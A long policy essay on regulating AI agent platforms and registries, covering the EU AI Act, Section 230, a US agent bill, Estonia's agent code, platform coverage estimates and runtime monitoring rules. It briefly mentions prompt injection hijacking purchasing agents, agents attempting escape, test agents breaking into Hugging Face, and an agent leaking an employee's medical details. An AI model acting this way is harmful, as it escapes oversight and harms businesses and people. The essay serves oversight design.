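The fee would discourage abuse that earns very little per attempt, but it would do less to stop the fake invoices. Sending 3,000 of them at one cent each would cost the fraudster €30, and a single victim who paid a €500 invoice would more than cover that. The fee would also burden some honest agents that make many tiny payments for data, because adding one cent to a payment of a tenth of a cent would multiply its cost by eleven.

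Broughel doubts that capital requirements would work on the agents that most worry Cowen and Pearson. The requirements can reach an agent that depends on lawful businesses, but a fully untethered agent is, almost by definition, beyond them. He doesn't think this ruins the idea, since banks' identity checks also miss some criminals and nobody proposes to abolish them. It seems right to judge the rules by how much they improve behaviour overall, but that improvement depends heavily on how many harmful agents need lawful services, which neither essay estimates.

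Hadfield and colleagues would limit agents' access to payments to stop rogue agents from building up wealth. They suggest checks before an agent can make transactions, limits on the kinds it can make, and procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. Rules that are too strict could push agents towards cryptocurrency, which has weaker identity checks and no easy way to reverse a payment, so they suggest that model developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly asks for it.

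That last measure has a weakness that helps the case for platform duties. Ansari notes that further training can remove safeguards inside a model, while controls outside it, such as a platform's, can survive. For example, someone could download an open-weight model and train away its reluctance to use cryptocurrency. An agent platform running the altered model could still block its payments, but nobody could block them if the person ran it at home.

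### Reporting incidents

A platform that discovers a new kind of fraud can block it for its own customers, but agents on other platforms remain exposed unless it reports the fraud. The 2025 paper on agent infrastructure proposes systems for people and agents to report incidents, and rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions. A rollback might cancel the order for forty pump seals, although it couldn't unsend an email. Rollbacks help even if only a few companies offer them, whereas an agent identifier is useful only if other businesses recognise it.

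*Governing AI Agents*, a policy paper that shares its title with Kolt's article, also recommends incident reporting. It proposes that leading AI developers and major deployers make voluntary safety commitments, which independent bodies would verify. Hadfield and colleagues propose "model deployment cards", reports in which AI companies would publish figures on misuse, attempts by agents to escape, cheating and other behaviour after release. They suggest publishing the cards every quarter and keeping some of the data for auditors or regulators. The cards would come from model developers, so agent platforms that don't develop models would have none to publish.

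In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan, who led the 2024 and 2025 papers, has since considered how much of this needs government. He expects companies to build spending limits, undo functions and ways for agents to identify themselves, because customers will want them. He is less confident that companies will protect against failures that hit many businesses at once, because few customers choose an agent based on how it affects everyone else's risk. For example, an attacker might hide instructions on a supplier's website and hijack the purchasing agents of every company that visits.

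To address that problem, he describes a system that pools anonymised data from different companies to look for signs of large-scale failure, and "circuit breakers" that temporarily restrict agents in an emergency, similar to the trading halts stock exchanges already use. He notes that US regulators standardised those halts after the 1987 crash, and that the US created a council to monitor risks across the financial system only after the 2008 crisis.

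Even so, Chan does not call for compulsory duties on platforms now. He thinks government is clearly needed only to provide access to official identity verification systems, so that an agent can show a supplier a government ID that the supplier can check. Otherwise, he would have public agencies test new agents, look for security flaws and collect data on where businesses use agents, then regulate if private systems fail. Whether that is enough depends partly on how bad the first large failure is.

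## What does the law already require of them?

Existing law puts most duties on the company that trained the model and the business that uses the agent. It usually covers an agent platform because of something else the platform does, such as training a model or selling a finished agent. Lawmakers in the United States and Estonia have since drafted bills specifically about agents, but those mostly don't regulate agent platforms either.

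### Providers, deployers and suppliers in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use what their systems produce. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) sets out the Act's three main roles. The first is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI. The second is the provider of an AI system, which develops the system or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The third is the deployer, which uses a system under its own authority.

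The Act has no separate role for a company that hosts other people's agents, so Amazon's role depends on what it sells. If Amazon sold a finished purchasing agent under its own name, it would be the system's provider and the bottling company would be the deployer. In the pump seal example, the bottling company's own programmer wrote the agent. Because a business can put a system into service for its own use, the bottling company is probably both provider and deployer, and Amazon only supplies parts.

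Claude Managed Agents is harder to classify, because Anthropic supplies the model and also runs the agent loop. Anthropic could be the provider of a general-purpose system that the customer merely uses, or a supplier of parts for the customer's own system.

For most agents the answer makes little difference, because most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are either safety components of certain regulated products or systems intended for use in eight listed areas, including education, employment and justice. The list covers screening job applicants but not ordering pump seals, so suppose the bottling company also wants an agent to screen applicants.

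It would have some time to prepare, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in June 2026. They will apply to the listed uses, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The duties of model developers have applied since August 2025.

### Article 25 and the open-source exemption

Article 25 covers companies that change or contribute to someone else's system. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. So if the bottling company rents a general office agent and uses it to rank job applicants, the company takes on the provider's duties, including risk management and documentation.

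A June amendment requires the original provider to help in that case. It must provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But none of this applies if the provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A platform could include such a statement in its terms, leaving the customer with all the duties and little information.

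The sentence may not be enough to exempt the platform itself from the high-risk rules. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, the contracts and the terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the rest of the material shows such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A platform that bans use for hiring in its terms but offers a template for ranking CVs would probably fail this test.

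Another part of Article 25 fits AgentCore better. It requires a company that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Amazon might have to explain, for example, how AgentCore's gateway applies rules and what its logs record. It would not have to check whether the hiring agent treats applicants fairly, or whether another customer's agent is sending fake invoices.

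This duty does not apply to anyone who offers tools, services or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless what they offer is a general-purpose AI model. The exemption covers LangGraph, as well as a volunteer who publishes a free MCP server and could not realistically sign a contract with everyone who downloads it. The official MCP Registry does not supply the tools it lists, so it seems to fall outside Article 25 altogether.

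If the bottling company builds its hiring agent from free parts and runs it on an office computer, it still has all of a provider's duties, but fewer suppliers must help it.

### Where the Act fits agents badly

The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, which somebody has to decide in advance. Classification is difficult even for ordinary software. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI. Agents are harder to classify because what they can do depends on their tools and permissions. An agent that analyses leases might become high-risk once a company uses it in a lawsuit. A platform might notice that a customer had connected an agent to a new tool, but the Act gives it no general duty to respond.

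The rules on human oversight have a similar gap. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can monitor and stop it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if risks arise. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these duties don't clearly oblige the deployer to set up the more complex oversight measures that the provider specifies. On a hosted platform, a third company with neither set of duties may control the stop button.

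Providers also have to report serious incidents once they can establish a causal link to their system. If the hiring agent rejects every applicant over 50, the fault might be in the model, in a tool that reads CVs or in the company's own instructions, and a different company may hold the records for each.

National authorities generally supervise high-risk systems, but the EU's AI Office supervises those where one company developed both the system and the underlying model. An agent that Anthropic sells would come under the AI Office, while another company's agent built on the same Claude model would come under a national authority. The AI Office had about 125 staff for all of its work in late 2025, while METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, mostly for risks from agents, had 30.

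EU law already includes one power that is somewhat like a chokepoint. When authorities have to get a dangerous system off the market, they can ask online service providers to restrict access to the interfaces people use to reach it. They could presumably ask a platform to cut off an agent in this way. But authorities must first identify a dangerous product, so the power would help little against a fraudster who opens a new account every week.

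Gardhouse and colleagues think regulators should pay more attention to the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape what agents do. They suggest pooling information in a central body such as the AI Office and making more use of contract, tort and financial law. They do not propose a duty on platforms, though their focus on tools and interfaces might seem to support one.

### Are agent platforms protected as hosts?

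The firms that receive fake invoices might try to sue the platform instead of relying on a regulator. The EU and the US both limit the liability of online services for what their users do, but they wrote these rules for services that store and show content.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosting services, which store information that users provide, are not liable for illegal content or activity they don't know about, as long as they act quickly when they find out. Monitoring can give a host knowledge in the legal sense. Authorities may not impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store, so if agent platforms count as hosts, some of the monitoring proposals would conflict with current EU law.

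A marketplace that stores skills easily fits the definition of a host, but an agent platform fits it only in part. The platform stores the fraudster's instructions, but a model wrote the 3,000 emails and the platform's machines sent them. Reed and colleagues cite an argument that when a user prompts a platform's own AI to produce content, the user and the platform provide it jointly, which takes the content outside the Digital Services Act. The EU's highest court has also refused protection to services that play an active role in their users' content. Under that test, a platform that only runs a customer's code has a better claim to protection than one that supplies the model and the loop.

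Britain's Online Safety Act has a related gap. When the regulator Ofcom investigated X, it could examine whether X had dealt with the risk of users coming across illegal AI-generated images on the site. Reed and colleagues note that Ofcom had no power to investigate the standalone Grok service for creating such images.

In the US, Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after the court ruling that penalised Prodigy for screening its users' posts. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This protection is stronger than the EU's because it generally applies even if the service knows about the content.

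Whether this covers agents is uncertain, for two reasons. First, the information has to come from someone other than the platform, and the statute counts anyone who helped create it, even in part, as a source. The platform has a good argument if the fraudster wrote the invoices and the agent only sent them, but a much weaker one if the fraudster supplied only a goal and the platform's own model wrote the invoices.

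The second reason is that sending a payment or placing an order is not obviously publishing. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed Santa Monica to forbid HomeAway and Airbnb from processing bookings for unlicensed homes. The court reasoned that the rule concerned the bookings and did not require the companies to monitor the listings. By the same logic, a rule against carrying out certain payments might not conflict with Section 230.

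Even without this protection, a platform would be liable only if the victim showed that it owed them a duty and breached it. Scholars disagree about how well existing law handles these questions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises several views. Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven thinks tort law needs only targeted changes. Christina Lee of the University of San Diego argues that the companies that design and market agents fall outside the categories of agency law, so courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them.

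China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI come closer to gatekeeping. They apply to services offered to the public, including through programming interfaces. A provider that discovers a user doing something illegal must take steps such as warning the user, restricting functions or suspending the service. It must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities. But the measures concern services that generate content, so it is not obvious how far they apply to an agent's actions.

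### The UK and critical suppliers

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its regulators mostly apply existing rules to the business that uses an agent. A joint statement from UK regulators on 30 October 2026 also emphasises the deployer. Data protection authorities have generally taken the same approach. Reed and colleagues describe a Dutch case in which the tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked thousands of people as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch regulator rejected this defence.

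Reed and colleagues agree that the business should remain primarily responsible, but they don't think it can manage risks that its suppliers create and don't disclose. Contracts are one remedy. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires financial firms that outsource important functions to make sure that the supplier discloses significant developments, cooperates with the regulator, and gives access to data and premises. Outsourcing companies have responded by offering special terms for financial firms. Suppliers of agents may resist such terms, because they would be making promises about behaviour they can't predict.

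The other remedy is to regulate the supplier directly. Under the UK's critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess itself every year, test how it would cope with various scenarios, and take part in incident exercises. Regulators also review it annually. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected the first designations of major AI providers by the end of the year. They focus mainly on model suppliers, but an agent platform could meet the same test for designation if enough banks came to depend on it.

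This is the closest UK law comes to placing a duty on the middle of the chain, and it has the advantage of covering only a few large companies. But it aims to prevent disruption. A platform could pass every test of its ability to recover from a power cut and still run the invoice fraudster's agent. A regime against misuse would need different duties, even if it designated companies in the same way.

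Reed and colleagues also see practical problems. Many suppliers are foreign, and their governments may object. Regulators may lack the expertise to understand what the suppliers report. If every country extended its own rules to the same few companies, those rules would overlap and sometimes conflict, especially on subjects such as online content, where countries disagree more than they do about finance.

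### The AI AGENT Act in the United States

Senator Warner's bill, S. 5051, would require a different kind of platform, large consumer services such as online shops, to let agents in. It would cover Amazon because of its shop, not because of AgentCore.

The bill would give users a right to appoint an agent to shop, manage content or change account settings for them. Covered platforms would have to provide an interface that gives authorised agents the same access as the user, on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. The June draft set the threshold for coverage at 50 million US customers or subscribers (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). The case for open access is partly about competition, since a shop that can exclude outside agents can steer customers to its own.

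In return, companies that provide these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before using the interface. Their agents would have to protect users' data, follow instructions, avoid self-dealing and record their actions in real time. An agent would need the user's express permission to delegate its authority to another agent. The FTC could deregister a provider that broke the rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that civil penalties could apply per user. A platform could refuse an agent but would have to report the refusal to the FTC.

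The bill contains several of the duties from the proposals, including identification, logs and a way to withdraw access, and places most of them on the company that provides the agent. The controls apply at a separate entrance for registered agents, and the bill doesn't address an agent that operates the user's browser and looks like the user. It wouldn't cover the fake invoices either, because the fraudster's agent needs only email.

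Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that some of the duties are technically possible yet. A record can show what an agent did, but not reliably why, and when several agents interact it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. Goodman also worries about giving the FTC a registration power after the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire FTC commissioners. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle who pays when an authorised agent makes an unauthorised purchase.

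S. 5051 is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

### Estonia's agent code

On 12 November 2026, Estonia's cabinet approved a bill for a state register where people could register an agent code, *Estonia’s Code for AI* reports (Teige, 2026). The bill amends the Public Information Act and needs parliament's approval to become law. It is meant to make clear whether a person or an agent took an action, according to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026). Supporters called the plan a bold step, and critics called it a PR stunt.

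The idea makes more sense in Estonia than it might elsewhere. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, explains that every resident has a personal code, which is not secret and works like an address. People use it to give each other limited authority. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, with rights the company has granted and can withdraw. When software does the same job with the owner's login, the tax office sees only the owner.

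In the design Ilves described in August, a person would get a second code for their machines, drawn from a visibly different series and kept in a separate register. Permissions would attach to that code much as they do to the accountant's. One code could serve dozens of agents, because people often change their software. The tax office would know that software had acted for a particular person, but not necessarily which software or whose platform it ran on.

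The government treats the narrower October version, with one agent per individual, as a trial and will decide on further steps after seeing how it works. Cybernetica called that draft incomplete and contradictory, and advised ministries not to approve it. Arne Ansper warned that agents with weaker security than the national ID card, but broad authority from their owners, could lower overall security. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system* reports that Estonia's data protection regulator has questioned what an entry in the register could prove.

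The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that the codes would not give agents identities and would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. Vahtras also said the state should regulate agents because people already give them their card details, Daily Baltic reports. The reply addresses the fear that Estonia is turning software into a legal person, but not Ansper's criticism. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, from the state IT authority RIA, sets out principles for agents that include limited permissions, authority that the owner can withdraw, and a record of what an agent did. These principles would meet some of the criticism if the finished system enforced them.

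An Estonian working group has argued that the limits on an agent should be built into the systems that receive its actions, ComplexDiscovery reports. The tax office, for instance, would refuse anything that an agent's owner had not authorised. This check would work equally well for an agent on AgentCore and one on a home computer, which no duty on platforms can achieve. But the approach depends on people using the code, and an agent that logs in with its owner's own details would look like its owner. The trial also excludes companies at first, so it won't show how well a register works for a business that runs hundreds of agents.

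## Are platforms few, and can agents run without them?

A duty on agent platforms covers only the agents that run on them. The number of platforms is fairly easy to estimate, but nobody knows what share of agent activity happens on them.

### A dozen platforms and no common measure

Microsoft sells Agent 365, which helps a company keep track of all its agents, including those on other companies' platforms. In November, Microsoft (2026) listed eleven other companies whose agents it was connecting: Amazon, Anthropic, Databricks, Google, OpenAI, Oracle, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow, Snowflake and UiPath. This is one vendor's list of partners and it leaves out small hosts, but it is a fair guide to where large businesses build agents. Including Microsoft, there are twelve companies, a number a regulator could easily deal with.

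At least among businesses, agent deployers far outnumber the platforms they use. By September 2025, Salesforce had closed over 12,500 deals for Agentforce, its agent platform, about half of them paid (Salesforce, 2025). One customer can sign several deals, but Agentforce alone probably had thousands of deployers. The deal count is now 15 months old.

A rule is easier to enforce when there are few platforms. How much harm it prevents depends on the share of agents it covers, and the figures that companies publish are of little use for estimating that share.

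Organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's agent inventory, in its first six months. Some of these agents run on other companies' platforms, so adding Microsoft's figure to a count from Amazon or Salesforce would count those agents twice. The number of registered agents is also a poor measure of use. Duprey (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents*, quotes a company figure of over 7.6 billion agent activities that customers had audited by late October. That averages about 150 per registered agent, or roughly one a day since the launch in May. A lot of the 50 million probably do very little, although customers may not audit every agent and many agents are new.

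Salesforce counts tasks instead. Its AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion in its latest quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). Faisal (2026) points out in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* that the company stopped reporting separate revenue for Agentforce in the same results. That removes one of the few measures that would be roughly comparable between companies.

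Nearly 90 percent of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, use Google's Gemini Enterprise platform, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). This figure counts customers, so a company with one pilot project would count the same as a company with 10,000 agents.

Some platforms, such as Agentverse and Virtuals Protocol, are built on blockchains. Dey and Viradecha describe these as open networks where anyone can register an agent without permission. They look small so far. Agentverse has 36,000 agents, about one for every 1,400 in Agent 365. But a customer whom Amazon had blocked could try one. The more decentralised a network is, the harder it is to say who would have to obey a rule.

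Tool registries are even harder to count, because anyone can publish a list of tools. ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, had more than 37,200 skills in late March, according to *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Report* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026). Since marketplaces copy their listings from the official MCP Registry, adding up registry totals would count many tools more than once. The totals also don't show how many agents use the listed tools.

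Estimating the platforms' coverage would require converting registered agents, tasks and customers into a single unit, then dividing by all agent activity, including unreported activity by programs on private computers. Estimates of the total are highly speculative. Dey and Viradecha cite a projection that the number of agents will grow more than a hundredfold between 2026 and 2036, possibly into the trillions. If a trillion is a hundred times today's number, there are already ten billion agents, 200 times as many as in Agent 365. The coverage of 0.7 in the earlier example was invented, and there is no reliable figure to replace it.

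### Running an agent without a platform

OpenClaw is the best-known example of an agent that people run for themselves. The security company SecurityScorecard found more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations open to the public internet, according to Chen and colleagues. The total was probably higher, because that figure leaves out installations that their owners had properly closed off, but the number of users could be smaller than the number of installations because one person can run several. Broughel notes that Cowen and Pearson's essay mentions thousands of hobbyists running open-source bots on their own machines, and that number looks like an understatement.

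Figures for agent frameworks are less useful because they don't show where the agents run. Google's Agent Development Kit had reached nearly 70 million downloads by mid-2026, but a developer who downloads it may well run the agent on Google's own platform. LangGraph can also be used on a large platform, as the bottling company's agent does on AgentCore.

Businesses have self-hosted agents too, sometimes without knowing it. In November, Microsoft announced tools that help companies find and contain agents on employees' devices, probably because some of its customers' staff run agents outside approved platforms.

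To run an agent without a platform, the invoice fraudster first needs a computer that stays on. The program that runs the agent's loop needs little computing power when the model is on someone else's servers, so an old laptop or a small server rented for a few euros a month is enough. The framework is free. The fraudster also needs an email account and access to a model, either through a developer that charges by the amount of text or by downloading an open-weight model.

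None of this takes a professional programmer. To install an agent, a user typically types some commands, pastes in a key from the model developer and connects a few accounts, and a chatbot can talk a beginner through it. Running an agent safely is much harder, as the 135,000 open installations suggest. Much of what a platform sells is this kind of safety, including isolated sessions, secure password storage and rules on what an agent may do. The bottling company would have to build these protections itself if it left AgentCore, but the fraudster can do without most of them.

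Running a good open-weight model is the expensive part. A model with a trillion parameters, each taking up half a byte, needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, while a top gaming graphics card has around 32. The fraudster could rent a group of data-centre chips by the hour, pay a company that serves open-weight models, or settle for a smaller model that fits on a home computer.

### Do better models keep people on platforms?

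In 2024, Chan and colleagues thought that companies serving agents or models to users probably accounted for a substantial fraction of agent activity. Their reasons were that the most capable models were available only through such companies and that using a company's service can be more convenient than running a system oneself.

Convenience still matters a lot. Access to the most capable models keeps people with those companies only if a model they can download wouldn't do the job.

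Writing 3,000 plausible invoices doesn't require the latest model, or even last year's, so for this kind of fraud, having to use a weaker model is no obstacle to leaving a platform.

Closed models' lead over open-weight models matters more for harms that only the newest models can cause. Suppose a new closed model is the first that can break into a well-defended type of server. Until an open-weight model can do the same, anyone who wants that ability has to get it from a company that can watch for misuse and close accounts. Server owners can use that time to fix the weakness. After that, the company's controls no longer matter for that attack. The protection is temporary, but it returns each time closed models move ahead.

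Even then, the company that serves the model has the control, and it need not be an agent platform. Someone running OpenClaw can pay for the newest closed model without using an agent platform.

### The people with most to hide leave first

A rule gives some users a much stronger reason to leave a platform than it gives others. The bottling company would find a new logging duty a small nuisance at worst, and moving its agent would take a programmer several weeks. The same duty could send the invoice fraudster to prison, and moving takes only an afternoon. Harmful users are therefore likely to leave at a higher rate than honest ones, and some will never have joined. Because of this selection, the platforms' share of all agent activity can be a very misleading guide to their share of harmful activity.

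In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 tasks are harmful, and 70,000 of the tasks run on platforms under the duty. If harmful tasks were as likely as any others to run there, the platforms would handle 70 of them. If selection reduces that to 30, coverage of all activity is still 0.7, but coverage of harmful activity is only 0.3.

With the other numbers as before, the platforms recognise half of the 30 and stop 12. Between three and four of those 12 go ahead elsewhere. The duty therefore prevents about 8 of the 100 harmful tasks instead of 20 (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.08). A regulator who looked only at market share would not see that the duty had lost more than half of its benefit.

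Selection also makes false alarms harder to defend. If the platforms wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless tasks, they still raise about 700 false alarms, because almost all the honest customers stay. But they now recognise only 15 harmful tasks instead of 35, so the number of false alarms for each harmful task recognised rises from 20 to about 47.

The figure of 8 may be too low, since it is based on the assumption that the harmful users who stay are as clever and determined as those who left, and they are probably less so. If the platforms recognised 70 percent of the harmful tasks that remain, and only a tenth of the blocked ones went ahead elsewhere, the duty would prevent about 15 (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.15). It could not prevent more than 30, however good the platforms became.

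Chan and colleagues point out that a user could hide without leaving platforms altogether, by building an agent out of systems from several companies. Each system might be too minor for the company behind it to bother with identifiers or monitoring. They also warn that a malicious user could run an agent independently to avoid detection. They don't estimate how many would, and both the 0.3 here and the 0.7 are invented.

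### What is left when there is no platform

An agent without a platform still needs a model, a computer to run on, tools, and usually someone to deal with. Each of these may involve a company that can refuse to serve it.

The company that serves the model is in the best position to detect and stop misuse. If OpenClaw runs on a closed model, the developer's servers receive the user's instructions and the results of tool calls, and they produce every new tool call. The developer could monitor all this and close the account of anyone sending fake invoices. But Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that some no-logging services for business customers also let them turn off safety filters. And the developer loses this control if the user runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

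Chan and colleagues think compute providers, the companies that rent out machines, could help oversee large deployments, which are noticeable because they use a lot of computing power. A provider that found one could ask the customer to prove that it uses identifiers or keeps logs. Businesses normally rent their computing, partly because it is cheaper at scale, so these checks could cover many agents that no agent platform hosts.

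But the provider first has to work out that a customer is running agents. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) reports that in December the head of AWS recommended its Graviton processor for agents and said the underlying hardware was not new. If agents run well on the same processors as other software, a customer's choice of machine reveals little about whether they are running agents. A large open-weight model needs specialised chips, which are easier to notice, but plenty of customers rent those for other purposes. The invoice fraudster's small server would attract no attention. Looking inside customers' machines would reveal more, but Chan and colleagues warn that, because a handful of companies dominate this market, watching their customers would amount to watching much of society.

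Tool providers can also set conditions. Chan and colleagues give the example of a bank that accepts only agents with identifiers from companies it trusts. An agent might get around this by posing as a human customer, perhaps with forged or stolen identity documents, but many users wouldn't bother because the interfaces made for software are more convenient. So the condition would work fairly well on users who only want to avoid paperwork.

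It would also push people towards whichever companies the banks trusted, and none of those might offer a good agent for someone who needs a less common language. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that such conditions could apply mainly to tools that can do serious damage, such as laboratory services that handle pathogens. That seems sensible, and it also helps with self-hosted agents, because a laboratory can check every customer who orders something dangerous, whatever software placed the order.

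Tool registries also keep some influence, since many people who run OpenClaw get their skills from ClawHub. ClawHub has had malicious skills, and removing them would protect users who have no platform protecting them. But it would not stop the invoice fraudster, who can write a skill in a text file.

The remaining option is to act at the receiving end, and Broughel's history of spam is encouraging here. There was no good place to stop spam from being sent, but the few companies that now handle most people's inboxes managed to filter it without knowing who had sent a message or what software had written it.

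The same companies could catch many of the 3,000 fake invoices, whether the fraudster used AgentCore, OpenClaw or no AI. They would see individual messages or many similar ones, but not the agent's instructions, so they might well miss a convincing invoice that differed for each victim. But this kind of control has a large advantage over a duty on platforms. The fraudster cannot avoid it by moving the agent, because the invoices still have to reach the victims.

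### If most harm is careless

Many people who cause harm aren't trying to avoid the rule, so the argument above doesn't apply to them. The manager whose agent orders forty pump seals has no reason to leave AgentCore and would be glad if something stopped the order. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI's own testing. If most harm is of this sort, selection matters much less.

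The number of harmful tasks prevented depends heavily on how many are careless rather than deliberate. Suppose, in a variation on the example, that careless harm is spread like other activity, so coverage is 0.7, and that 5 percent of blocked careless tasks go ahead elsewhere. For deliberate harm, coverage is 0.1 and 30 percent of blocked tasks go ahead elsewhere. Detection and power to interrupt are the same as before for both. The duty then prevents about 22 of the 100 harmful tasks if 80 are careless, but only about 8 if 20 are.

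The real mix of careless and deliberate tasks is unknown and may differ for each kind of harm. Fraud is deliberate by definition, while wrong orders and deleted files are mostly accidents. Some harmful tasks also do more damage than others. If each deliberate task did ten times as much damage as a careless one, the duty would prevent only about a tenth of the damage, even if 80 of the 100 tasks were careless.

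Some careless people also run agents without platforms. The owners of those 135,000 open OpenClaw installations were careless, and presumably not trying to hide, since they had left their agents where strangers could find them. No duty on AgentCore would have reached them. The reply is therefore strongest for businesses, which have reasons unrelated to regulation to pay for a platform.

Some measures could reach careless people who run their own agents. An employer can restrict an agent on an employee's laptop, and Microsoft's new controls are supposed to do this without also cutting off the employee. For everyone else, Chan and colleagues suggest free, open-source software that adds an identifier to an agent, and an independent body that certifies the identifier is valid. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites and helped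 make secure connections common.

They also suggest that courts could consider such measures when deciding how liable people are for agents they run themselves. That would give the bottling company a reason to identify its purchasing agent and keep logs even if it moved the agent to an office computer, but it wouldn't give the fraudster one, because he doesn't expect to end up in court.

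## What can platforms and registries see that others cannot?

A duty on platforms could be worthwhile even if many agents run elsewhere, provided that platforms notice harm that nobody else does. The table shows what each party can normally observe when the bottling company's agent orders a pump seal. The agent runs on AgentCore and uses another company's model, and the receiving website is the supplier's ordering site.

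| | Model developer | Agent platform | Tool registry | Tool provider | Deployer | Receiving website |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tool calls | Those its model writes | Yes | No | Calls to its own tool | Yes, if it keeps logs | Requests that reach it |
| Credentials | Usually not | Yes | No | Any login for its tool | Yes | The login used |
| Spending | Amounts in the text | Amounts in tool calls | No | Its own charges | Yes | This order |
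| Sequence of actions | Steps its model handles | Steps on the platform | No | Repeated calls to its tool | Steps on all its systems | Actions on its site |
| User's identity | Its customer's account | The deployer's account, often the user's login | No | Account holder, if any | Yes | Account holder |
| Final effect | What tools report back | What tools report back | No | Effects within its service | Usually, in time | Effects on its site |

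The deployer can see the most. The bottling company, for example, knows who asked for the seal, why, and whether it arrived. This doesn't help when the deployer is the fraudster, and an honest deployer sees only its own agents, whereas a platform could notice that forty new accounts were all sending similar invoices.

The platform's advantage over the model developer is smaller than supporters of platform duties suggest, because the developer usually receives the instructions and tool results too. The platform sees more in a few situations. For example, it may handle the agent's logins and the requests that the agent's code makes without consulting the model. A business might also use one developer's cheap model to read documents and another developer's better model to write emails, in which case only the platform sees the whole job.

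Many platforms belong to model developers. Of the twelve large companies counted earlier, at least five train their own models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. When Anthropic runs a customer's agent on Claude Managed Agents, it runs both the model and the loop, so it sees both, except for whatever the customer keeps on its own machines. A duty on platforms would so often fall on a company that regulators could already reach as a model developer.

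### Harms that appear only in a sequence

Suppose the bottling company also has an office agent that plans shifts. The agent is allowed to read medical certificates to see who is off sick, and to email outside firms to book temporary workers. One morning it reads that a forklift driver is having chemotherapy, and it mentions this when it emails a temp agency for a replacement. The company had permitted both steps, but together they gave an outside firm an employee's medical information.

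Ordinary access controls would not prevent this, because they allow or block the agent's use of email regardless of what it has just read. A filter that checks each email might catch the word "chemotherapy", but it would probably miss "his treatment will last until spring". In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue that such violations depend on the whole sequence of steps, so a check has to take the earlier ones into account.

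Each rule would take four inputs: which agent is acting, what it has done so far, what it is about to do, and a record shared by all of the organisation's agents. The rule would turn these into a score from 0 to 1, which is treated as the probability that the proposed action would break it.

One of their rules uses a sensitivity rating for each source of data. If the medical certificates are rated 8 out of 10, any email the agent sends outside the company after reading one scores 0.8. The same email would score 0 if the agent had read nothing sensitive. Another of their rules gives a higher score as a task gets longer, and it gives 0.5 when the agent has used half of its permitted steps. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, and the company could have the agent stop and ask a manager whenever this score exceeds, say, 0.7.

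The 0.9 is less precise than it looks. A sensitivity rating of 8 out of 10 does not mean an 80 percent chance of a leak, and the formula gives the chance of breaking at least one rule only if the rules are independent. The sensitivity rule is also crude because it depends on what the agent has read, not on what the email contains. An email that asked for a driver without giving the reason would get the same score. The paper has no experiments, so it can't show how many false alarms such rules would cause.

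More importantly for platform duties, somebody has to supply the ratings. Amazon can see the agent open a file and send an email, but it may not know that the file is confidential unless the bottling company has labelled it. Without a label, Amazon would have to guess from the file's contents.

The case for a central view is stronger when several agents are involved. Kaptein and his co-authors describe a financial firm that must keep its advisers' confidential information away from its traders. An adviser's agent reads about a pending deal and then gives a task to a trader's agent. Neither agent by itself has done anything forbidden, so only someone who can see both can detect the problem. If the two agents use models from different developers but run on one platform, the platform can see both and neither developer can.

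### Where the platform's view runs out

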